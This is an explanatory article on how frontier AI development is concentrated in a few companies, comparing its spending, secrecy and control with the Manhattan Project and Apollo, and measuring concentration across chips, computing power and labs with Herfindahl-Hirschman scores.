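# The concentration of frontier AI in a few labs, and the comparison with the Manhattan Project

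## The Manhattan Project, the frontier labs and how the two came to be compared

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 only a handful of companies, known as frontier labs, train such models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. American officials, company executives and their critics often liken the labs' work to the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme in which the United States, with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs. Some use the comparison to describe what the companies are doing, and others to demand that the government do the work instead.

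### The wartime programme

The Manhattan Project ran from 1942 to 1946. Scientists in Germany had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that an extremely powerful bomb might be possible. After Pearl Harbor, the Army Corps of Engineers took on building it. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Corps created a "Manhattan District" with headquarters in New York on 13 August 1942, and Colonel Leslie Groves took command on 17 September. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Leaders Leslie Richard Groves Jr* records that Groves acquired 1,250 tons of Congolese uranium the next day and approved a site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the day after that. He approved Los Alamos, New Mexico, in November and Hanford, Washington, in January 1943.

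Physicists saw two possible routes to a bomb. One used uranium-235, an isotope that makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium, and the other used plutonium, a newly discovered element that a nuclear reactor could produce. Neither process was proven, so the army pursued both. Oak Ridge enriched uranium by three technologies in parallel, Hanford made plutonium, and a laboratory at Los Alamos under J. Robert Oppenheimer designed the bombs. Groves recruited private companies, including DuPont, Union Carbide, Tennessee Eastman and Stone & Webster, to do much of the building. Hundreds of thousands of people worked on the project, and very few of them knew its purpose, as the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* notes. The first test took place on 16 July 1945. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, and more than 200,000 people had died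 as a direct result by the end of the year. In 1946 Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission to take over.

Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to factories. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the total at $1,890 million through the end of 1945, including $1,188 million for Oak Ridge, $390 million for Hanford and $74 million for Los Alamos. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) calculates from the same figures that about 80% of the spending went to plants for fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that sustain a chain reaction, and only 4% to Los Alamos. He concludes that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. The project also cost far more than planned. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology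 R&D Programs* (2009) gives an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944 and an eventual cost of $2.2 billion for 1942 to 1946.

### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model starts as a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, a lab needs specialised chips, chiefly the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells, and data: text from the web and books, computer code, images, and material generated by earlier models. The lab's researchers choose a design and test it on small models before the lab commits to a large one.

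In the main training run the network predicts the next fragment of a text, called a token, and an algorithm nudges the parameters in whatever direction would have made the prediction better. The chips repeat this over trillions of tokens. Compute is the field's word for the computing power involved, and engineers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb is

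C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Take an invented model with one trillion parameters, all of them active at every step, and 20 trillion tokens of data. Its training run needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take some 9,500 years over it, and 100,000 such chips would take about five weeks. A lab therefore has to own or rent a very large number of chips at once, together with the buildings and electricity to run them. Accountants class the purchase of such long-lived assets as capital expenditure, or capex.

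More training follows, in which the lab rewards the model for solving problems correctly or for giving answers that human raters prefer. The lab then tests the model and deploys it, through its own apps or through a connection that other businesses build into their software. Running the finished model is called inference. Each user question takes some compute, so labs still need chips after training ends. Some developers publish the trained parameters of their models, which anyone can then download and run. These are called open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the parameters of their leading models.

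Several labs say they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains.

### Who the labs are and who pays for them

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, relies heavily on outside investors. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion in new investment in February, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. By March the round had reached $122 billion. In November OpenAI raised roughly $11 billion more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to unnamed people cited in the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. The investors included the fund managers Coatue and T. Rowe Price. OpenAI had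 first sought $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but lowered its target when AI shares fell.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Amazon held 14.6% of the company at the listing and Google 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). None of those shares carries a vote, and Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through a single share of a special class. Google bought part of its stake in a $26 billion private placement alongside Microsoft and the chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC. Amazon and Google also rent chips to Anthropic and resell its models, but they sell their own models that compete with Claude too. The venture investors Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia had led a $65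 billion round in May, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic $1.4 trillion IPO*.

Anthropic is the first major standalone AI lab to go public, though Financial Express calls it the first major lab of any kind. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had merged with his rocket company SpaceX, which listed its shares earlier in 2026. Before the listing, xAI had raised $20 billion, including $3 billion from the Saudi company Humain. SpaceX's AI business, now called Super Intelligence, had $7.6 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and $16.4 billion of capital expenditure, according to the Hindustan Times' *SpaceX AI growth puts Nvidia and CoreWeave stocks in focus*. To buy more GPUs, SpaceX has secured $40 billion of financing, which Musk described as mainly debt, according to the news site stol.it's *Musk: SpaceX sichert sich 40 Milliarden Dollar für KI-Chips*.

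Google DeepMind and Meta do not need such funding rounds. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. Advertising supplies much of the money for both. In China, Alibaba also pays for its models out of a large existing business. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund and became known for open-weight models, was nearing a $12 billion funding round in October, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

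The labs share many backers. Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft, Sequoia and Coatue have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. The number of rival labs therefore overstates the number of independent sources of money behind them.

### How the comparison entered AI policy

Americans had called for new Manhattan Projects long before they wanted one for AI. In Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project*, the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar quotes Wellerstein's observation that somebody called for one almost every week, for cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements. Jogalekar objects that the bomb project had a well-defined goal and rested on physics that was largely settled by the summer of 1942, which is not true of most research that people compare with it.

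Around 2018, people also began calling for a Manhattan Project for AI. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called for a crash programme in the Washington newspaper *The Hill*. Ron Brachman, who had directed cognitive-systems research at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, said that it would probably take a Manhattan Project to give an AI system the competence of a three-year-old. In 2019, Martin and Halina collected these calls in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* and rejected the comparison. They argued that the bomb's builders worked from known principles towards a clear goal and knew from the first test that they had succeeded, whereas AI researchers did not understand the principles of intelligence and could not agree on how they would recognise AGI. They added that the war had brought the relevant experts into a single effort,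 with nearly unlimited funds and the fear of a German bomb to drive them, while AI researchers worked for competing companies.

Martin and Halina's point about money is now the most outdated. They put the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $30 billion in present-day money and saw no AI project close to that, but OpenAI raised four times as much in its March 2026 round alone. Their point about the goal has held up better, since people still disagree about what would count as AGI.

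The comparison reached the centre of American policy in 2024. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness*, predicting that the US government would end up running its own AGI project within a few years. In November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" while visiting Oak Ridge National Laboratory. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes the Commission and Wright as signs of how common the nuclear comparison has become in Washington. In November 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to apply AI to scientific research. The order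 likened the programme's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project.

Scholars had meanwhile built up a literature on the lessons of nuclear history for AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 such works, many of them about arms control and inspection rather than the building of the bomb. Critics in this literature object that a nuclear weapon is a narrow military device, while AI has uses across the economy and private companies play a much larger part in developing it. Hatz replies that a precedent can be useful even where the two cases differ. She cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security and concluded that AI developers should not put off safety research in the hope that secrecy will give them a long lead. Gibbons worries more about the analogy's effect on policy, but she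 also sees a parallel between the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company, who can be similarly alone in deciding to release a model that others may misuse.

### Six claims in one phrase

The Commission's recommendation and Wright's remark came three months apart, but they conflict. The commissioners wanted Congress to start a project, while Wright was describing one that he took to be already under way. A person who calls frontier AI a Manhattan Project may be making any of several claims, each of which can be true while another is false: that the effort is as large as the original, that few people or organizations control it, that the state directs it, that it is secret, that it aims at one decisive weapon, or that it ought to become a government project.

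Size is the easiest feature of the Manhattan Project to separate from the others. Brookings puts American spending on the bomb through August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 dollars, and spending on tanks from 1942 to 1945 at $64 billion. The state directed the tank programme too, but the existence of tanks was no secret and no single tank was going to end the war. The Apollo programme, also federally directed, cost over four times as much as the bomb after inflation and pursued its one goal in public.

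An industry can be concentrated without being under state control. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market. Four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a single firm scores the maximum of 10,000. The index does not measure whether the state or private owners are in charge. In the Manhattan Project, the army set the task for Groves's dozens of private contractors, while Anthropic's founders control their company.

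The labs are less secretive than the Manhattan Project was. They keep their models' parameters and many of their training methods secret, but they sell their products openly, and Anthropic's public prospectus lists its largest shareholders and how much computing it has promised to buy. During the war, the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking about the Manhattan Project at all.

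The Congressional Research Service points out that the government was the customer for the bomb. Anthropic counts more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, which suggests that its work does not have a single military purpose. AI could still be a decisive weapon in a contest between states, even if it was built for office work.

The last claim is a recommendation, so a description of the labs can't settle it. Its strongest form is that a country or alliance should have a centralised project, in which only one organisation trains frontier models. Someone may want such a project because today's private effort looks nothing like the Manhattan Project, while someone else may think the two are closely alike and take that as a warning. Martin and Halina accept only one likeness, and it is a warning. In the Franck Report of 1945, a group of physicists at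 the University of Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb militarily, and the government used it anyway.

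## How AI spending compares in size with the Manhattan and Apollo programmes

The capital expenditure of four American technology companies will come to about 2.2% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in 2026. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4% in their most expensive years, so the companies are spending more than five times as much as a share of GDP. But their figure covers far more than frontier research. Anthropic, the only standalone lab whose accounts are public, spends a much smaller share of GDP on research and training than the army spent on the Manhattan Project.

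### What the bomb and the Moon landings cost

The choice of yardstick changes even the comparison between the two government programmes, as these figures from the Congressional Research Service show.

| | Manhattan Project (1942–46) | Apollo (1960–73) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in money of the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Average per year, 2008 dollars | $4 billion | $7 billion |
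| Share of federal spending, peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Share of GDP, peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The Manhattan Project and Apollo took the same share of GDP at their peaks, but Apollo took more than twice the share of federal spending because the wartime federal budget was much larger relative to GDP. If the Manhattan Project's 1% of federal spending came to 0.4% of GDP, the whole federal budget was about 40% of GDP. The same calculation for Apollo gives about 18%. Share of federal spending doesn't apply to AI companies, which mostly spend their own and their investors' money.

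Adjusting for inflation converts past spending to later prices but doesn't account for economic growth. Martin and Halina's 2019 figure of about $30 billion is the inflation-adjusted cost of the whole Manhattan Project. A government that spent 0.4% of GDP on a project in 2026 would spend about $131 billion in that year alone. The inflation-adjusted figure therefore makes the Manhattan Project look cheap, although the project took a large share of a much smaller economy.

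Peak-year shares don't reflect how long a programme lasted. NASA spent $3.0 billion on Apollo in fiscal year 1966, its peak, which was about 15% of the eventual total. That total was equal to about 2.6% of 1966 GDP. The whole Manhattan Project cost about 1% of a year's output in the wartime economy, which produced a little over $220 billion a year. Apollo was the larger commitment relative to the economy, but the government spread it over 14 years instead of five.

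Sources disagree about Apollo's share of GDP at its peak. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, give 0.4% for the Manhattan Project and 0.8% for Apollo, and use these shares to estimate how large a training run a national project could pay for. The Congressional Research Service gives 0.4% for Apollo. Its figure covers Apollo alone, which received $3.0 billion of the $4.5 billion it gives for NASA in 1966, while Berg and Ho's covers all of NASA. Including the rest of NASA raises the 0.4% to about 0.6%, which closes only half of the gap. A share of 0.8% would require about $6 billion of NASA spending that year, so Berg and Ho must also be using a larger figure for NASA's budget.

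Chessen and Martell (2025), in the Lawfare article *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, say that both programmes consumed about 0.4% of GDP "annually". That matches the Congressional Research Service's figure for the peak year but is too high as an average. Before adjusting for inflation, Apollo cost about $1.4 billion in an average year, less than half its 1966 cost. Apollo's total also depends on what is included, and NASA has published both $19.4 billion and $25.4 billion. The lower figure includes the first studies for Apollo but leaves out the Skylab space station and the 1975 joint flight with the Soviet Union.

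The Manhattan and Apollo programmes had far more workers than any standalone AI lab. About 130,000 people were working on the Manhattan Project at its peak in mid-1944, and about 400,000 on Apollo at its height, most of them for contractors. These figures overstate the difference in size, however, because they include the people who built the plants and rockets, while a lab's payroll leaves out the people who make its chips and build its data centres.

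AI uses far more electricity than the Manhattan Project did. The project's uranium plants at Oak Ridge drew around 300 megawatts at their peak in 1945. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a Brookings Institution paper, takes 200 megawatts as the size of a representative AI training campus, which would use as much electricity in a year as 170,000 average American households. It estimates that developers will complete 183,000 megawatts of such capacity in the United States by 2032. At the same ratio, that capacity would use as much electricity as about 155 million households, more than the country has.

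### What the technology companies spend

Most of the money for AI data centres comes from a few very large companies. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $410 billion on capital expenditure in 2025 and, as of the first quarter of 2026, planned to spend $725 billion that year, according to Financial Times figures in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*. By late October, Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, a total of $720–740 billion according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. At that rate, they spend the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project every two to three weeks.

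To turn these sums into shares of GDP, one divides them by the output of the same year. US GDP in 2025 was $30,762 billion, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment*. So for 2025:

$410 billion ÷ $30,762 billion = 1.3%

The year 2026 is not over, so its GDP is an estimate. In the second quarter the economy was producing at a rate of about $32.5 trillion a year. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, in BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), reports that GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2% in the third quarter, before adjustment for inflation, which takes it to about $33 trillion. If the fourth quarter is similar, the average for the year will be about $32.7 trillion. With the middle of the companies' range:

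$730 billion ÷ $32,700 billion = 2.2%

In 2025, the four companies' capex as a share of GDP was over three times the Manhattan Project's at its peak, and in 2026 it will be more than five times as large. The 2026 share is also nearly three times the 0.8% that Berg and Ho give for all of NASA. The companies' spending over the two years adds up to about 3.5% of a year's GDP, compared with 2.6% for Apollo over its whole life.

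### What the companies' figure includes and leaves out

Some of this money has nothing to do with AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses and delivery depots. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion of capex, or about 65%. If that proportion holds for the year, excluding the rest of Amazon's capex lowers the four companies' total by about $77 billion and their share of GDP to 2.0%. That figure still overstates AI spending, because cloud companies also run ordinary websites and databases. Microsoft's finance chief also attributed $25 billion of its planned spending to higher memory chip prices, which add no computing power.

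But the figure leaves out several large spenders. Adding the software company Oracle, which also builds data centres for AI, raises the forecast for 2026 to $801 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026), which draws on Van Nieuwerburgh's paper. SpaceX, which owns xAI, plans to spend another $88.1 billion that year, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. Together these six companies would spend about 2.7% of GDP, though SpaceX's sum presumably includes rockets and satellites. Outside developers also build data centres and lease them to the technology companies, and much of that cost does not appear in the companies' capex.

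The calculation also divides the companies' worldwide spending by American GDP, whereas the Manhattan Project built its factories in the United States. Much of the equipment in American data centres is imported, and imports do not count towards GDP. The 2.2% therefore compares the companies' spending with the size of the American economy, but it isn't the share of American output that comes from AI construction.

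Van Nieuwerburgh avoids the first of these difficulties by starting from data centres planned in the United States. He estimates that one gigawatt of AI capacity costs about $41 billion. The 183 gigawatts he expects by 2032, plus work on another 118 gigawatts due later, would cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. This projection is demanding because spending in the first two years is well below that average, so the remaining six would have to average more than 4%. Developers would also need electricity, equipment and loans to finish what they have planned, and he discusses the risk of delays in all three.

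Even the capex that goes to AI is mostly not for frontier research. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent much of their computing power to other businesses, and Meta runs AI inside its own apps. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). But the cloud companies' accounts don't show how much of the total is for research, because some of their customers are frontier labs that rent the chips to train models.

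Finally, the total combines the spending of four rivals, but each plans to spend enough on its own to match the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, before any deduction for spending unrelated to AI. Meta plans to spend the least, and its $135–145 billion is still slightly more than 0.4% of GDP. Some of this spending duplicates work, because the companies train similar models. The army also duplicated work by pursuing three enrichment technologies, but it did so under a single commander.

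### What one lab spends on research and training

Labs' accounts are a closer measure of the effort to build frontier models, and Anthropic published its own while preparing to list its shares. It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that free access to Claude took at most $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, almost five times as much as a year earlier. The estimate is rough because Anthropic runs all its computing as a shared pool and does not disclose how it divides the cost.

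The $5.93 billion leaves out researchers' pay. Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in those six months, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, so its operating costs were about $17 billion. About a third of revenue, or $5.5 billion, went on serving customers, marketing and fees to the companies that resell Claude. The remaining $11.4 billion is an upper limit on research and training spending, because it also includes administration. Anthropic's much larger net loss of $80.7 billion doesn't measure its spending, because most of it is an accounting charge that arose when investors' convertible notes gained value along with the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

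Doubling Anthropic's half-year spending on research and training gives an annual rate of between $12 billion and $23 billion. That is 0.04% to 0.07% of GDP, or between about a tenth and a sixth of the Manhattan Project's peak share. In inflation-adjusted dollars, Anthropic spends more per year than the project did, since Martin and Halina's figure of $30 billion for the project averages $6 billion a year over five years.

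The result also depends on which part of the Manhattan Project we compare a lab with. Los Alamos accounted for only 4% of the project's cost, or about $1.2 billion on the same conversion. Anthropic spends about five times that in six months on computing for training, research and internal use. But a large training run, with its enormous number of chips, has more in common with the factories at Oak Ridge than with Los Alamos. If so, the cost of the whole project is the fairer comparison.

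Anthropic may not be typical. OpenAI has filed its own listing documents confidentially, so no comparable figures for it are public, and Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are parts of larger companies. Adding a lab's spending to the cloud companies' capital spending would also count some money twice, because Anthropic's payments to Amazon and Google help cover the cost of chips already included in those companies' totals.

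The gap between Anthropic and the Manhattan Project could narrow quickly. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's five largest computing contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year, about 0.3% of today's GDP, once suppliers have delivered the equipment. If Anthropic still used two-thirds of its computing for research and other internal purposes, that portion would equal roughly half the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. The contracts would cost more than twice Anthropic's annual revenue at the second-quarter pace, so the company would need far more income to pay for them.

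### Railways, highways and telecoms

AI spending resembles a railway boom more than a government weapons programme. The Irish Times, citing Van Nieuwerburgh's paper, reports that investment in American railways averaged 2.2% of GDP between 1870 and 1890, and that spending on highways averaged 1.1% between 1956 and 1973. The four technology companies will reach the railways' average share in 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh projects spending of 3.6% of GDP a year, which would exceed the American booms in railways, highways, canals, electrification and telecommunications.

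Mint's *The AI build-out is becoming the biggest economic bet in US history* bases its headline on that projection. The claim holds for annual spending but not for the total. Eight years of AI spending at 3.6% of GDP add up to about 29% of a year's GDP, while twenty years of railway building at 2.2% add up to about 44%. To match the railways, the AI companies would have to keep spending at the projected rate for another four years after 2032.

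Railway companies raised private money in the hope that paying traffic would follow, and the AI companies are doing much the same. The highways are a weaker precedent, since taxpayers funded most of them. The army needed no income from the bomb, and in early 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls a "blank check". Technology companies have to report to investors every three months. In October, after Alphabet reported disappointing results, its shares fell by almost 13% in a day, cutting its market value by about $500 billion. Chittum links the fall to slowing growth in Google's search business as well as to heavy spending. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, went from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion within a year.

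The companies are also starting to borrow as railway builders did. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, the combined capital spending of the four and Oracle rose from 38% of the cash from their operations in 2020 to nearly 69% in 2025. It is forecast to reach 113% in 2026, when that cash would no longer cover it. Property developers, private lenders and infrastructure funds now provide some of the money. They own the data centres and lease them to the technology companies, which keeps much of the debt off those companies' books. Meta, for instance, has a 20% stake in projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029, according to Fitzgerald.

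Van Nieuwerburgh warns that such arrangements can spread losses in ways outsiders struggle to see, because many of the lenders depend on the same few tenants. Something similar happened around 2000, when many telecoms companies that had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable failed because traffic grew more slowly than they had expected. Their cables remained useful to later owners.

Much of the equipment in an AI data centre will not last that long. Of the $8.2 billion that Van Nieuwerburgh gives for a 200-megawatt campus, about $5.6 billion pays for computing equipment and $2.6 billion for the buildings and power supply. Google expects its servers and networking equipment to last about six years, so an owner who builds too much has roughly that long to find customers before most of the investment needs replacing.

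## How much capital and computing power a few companies hold

Five American companies owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and one Dutch company makes every machine that can print the most advanced chips. The labs are less concentrated than their suppliers. OpenAI probably used more computing power than any other lab, but four rivals each had at least a third as much.

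### Measuring concentration

Suppose four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a market. The three-firm share adds up the largest three and comes to 90%. The HHI squares every share before adding:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight. A market split 70, 10, 10 and 10 also has a three-firm share of 90%, but it scores 5,200. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score: 3.3 for the first market and 1.9 for the second.

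US merger guidelines have treated a market with a score above 1,800 as highly concentrated since 2023, when the agencies lowered the threshold from 2,500. Older guidelines called a market moderately concentrated if its score was between 1,000 and 1,800. A firm in a market with a high score may still be unable to raise its prices, because its customers are powerful or new firms can easily enter.

### The chips and the machines that make them

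Several companies work on an AI chip before it reaches a data centre. Engineers at a company such as Nvidia design it with specialised software. A factory, usually in Taiwan, prints the circuits onto silicon with machines that use extreme-ultraviolet light. A packaging plant then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it running. Akimitsu's paper on chokepoints in this supply chain (2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*) gives HHI scores for many of these steps, as well as for cloud services and the models themselves. The figures are the latest available in July 2026.

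| Layer | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest of three firms, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Chip-design software | Three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| Use of models on one platform | Largest firm, 19% | 1,149 |

Akimitsu calculates these scores by squaring the market share of each firm named in a source. Small firms reported only as a group count toward the market total, but Akimitsu does not square their combined share, so each score is a lower bound. The packaging score, for example, is the square of TSMC's 90% share. Akimitsu also grades every figure by how directly it measures the layer, from official counts down to stand-ins. The cloud score is a stand-in because it uses each company's share of 2025 cloud revenue instead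 of its installed computing capacity.

For some steps in the chip supply chain, the only available figure is the leading producers' share. Taiwan has 92% of leading-edge chip fabrication, and five firms make 90% of silicon wafers. Nvidia supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the class of chip that includes GPUs. That share alone would add about 7,400 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration.

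The most concentrated mineral in the chain is gallium, a metal used in some chips. China produces about 99% of it, which gives it a score of 9,804. Akimitsu argues that the danger is losing the supply, because a higher price would hardly matter. Gallium is a negligible part of the cost of a chip. If it were 0.1%, doubling its price would raise the cost of the chip by 0.1%, but a factory that needs gallium can't make chips without it. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in 2024.

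Akimitsu finds that geology mostly does not cause this kind of concentration. China processes 93% of the world's graphite but holds 32% of the reserves, and it refines 79% of the cobalt with 1.3% of the reserves. For every mineral with reported reserves, concentration is lowest for ore in the ground, higher for mining and highest for refining where a refining figure exists. Governments could therefore pay for refineries elsewhere, though building them takes years. Competition authorities can do little, because an American agency cannot break up a Chinese industry or create a second ASML. Akimitsu concludes that public debate has focused on the model companies, the least concentrated part of the chain.

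The scores rise towards the raw materials, but they aren't all comparable. Akimitsu measures concentration among countries for minerals but mostly among firms for chips, and China's gallium may come from several competing companies. Akimitsu also defines some layers more narrowly than others. Packaging is one physical step, while cloud infrastructure covers everything from AI training to ordinary websites. Using the broad, lower figure for cloud exaggerates the contrast between the layers, because cloud is at the low end of the scale, though Akimitsu says it understates the contrast.

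### Who owns the chips and who uses them

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The group tracks AI chips after their sale and adds up different types by converting them into equivalents of one Nvidia chip, the H100. The conversion is based on peak speed at simple 8-bit arithmetic, so a chip that is 2.3 times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s.

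Google owns the largest share of the computing power sold since 2022, around 25%, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. If the other four companies split their combined 46% equally, the five contribute about 1,150 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration. If they split it as unequally as possible without any of them passing Google, the total is about 1,700. Ownership of AI chips is therefore moderately concentrated if many owners share the other 29%.

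About three quarters of Google's computing power comes from TPUs, chips it designs itself. These make up nearly a fifth of the world total, which leaves at most about 81% for Nvidia, a little less than the 86% that Akimitsu's paper takes from analysts' estimates. But even a 70% share would add 4,900 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration. Nvidia's customers are concentrated too. Epoch AI notes the company's disclosure that its largest four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue.

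Most frontier labs rent their chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) separately estimates how much computing power five labs used in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined. The last column gives each lab's share of the five labs' total.

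| Lab | H100 equivalents, best estimate | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| xAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have ranked first. Google and Meta don't disclose how much of their computing power goes to their labs, so their figures are especially uncertain. OpenAI reports that its capacity, measured in electrical power, grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Its newer chips also do more computation per watt, so Epoch AI estimates that its computing power grew about 17-fold.

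The five labs together used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a world total of more than 15 million in January 2026, so the labs' share was about 40%. Much of the rest is used to choose advertisements, recommend posts or run smaller companies' software, or belongs to Chinese firms. Epoch AI says the leading labs may take a much larger share within a few years. Their growth would then depend more directly on how fast the world produces chips.

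It is harder to say who owns the largest data centres. Property developers or outside investors own part of some xAI sites, and will own part of Hyperion, a site Meta is building. Amazon built its Rainier campus to train and run Anthropic's models. Labs often rent capacity from competitors. SpaceX, which owns xAI, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, and Meta rents from Google.

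### Counting models and weighing them

The field looks far less concentrated when measured by the number of models each developer releases. Akimitsu does this with Epoch AI's database, which lists 164 frontier models for 2025, and gets a concentration score of about 490. A field of 20 developers with about eight releases each would get about the same score. But this method counts a small model that few people use as much as the most capable model of the year. A developer with few releases can even lower the field's score by releasing a minor model.

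In the following invented market, two large labs release two models each and six small developers release one each.

| | Share of models | Share of compute | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab A | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Large lab B | 20% | 38% | 34% |
| Each of six small developers | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| HHI | 1,400 | 3,968 | 4,762 |

The columns describe the same companies and differ only in what we count. The market is moderately concentrated if we count models, and close to a duopoly if we count compute or revenue.

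The shares of computing power in Epoch AI's estimate give the five labs a concentration score of about 2,220, above the American threshold of 1,800 for high concentration. Five equal labs would score 2,000, so the differences between their shares add little. Most of the gap between 490 and 2,220 comes from leaving out the smaller developers. The estimate also leaves out every Chinese lab. If all the missing developers together used just over a tenth of the total, and none of them was large, the score would fall below 1,800. Concentration is therefore close to the threshold between moderate and high, and it isn't possible to tell from the available data which side it is on.

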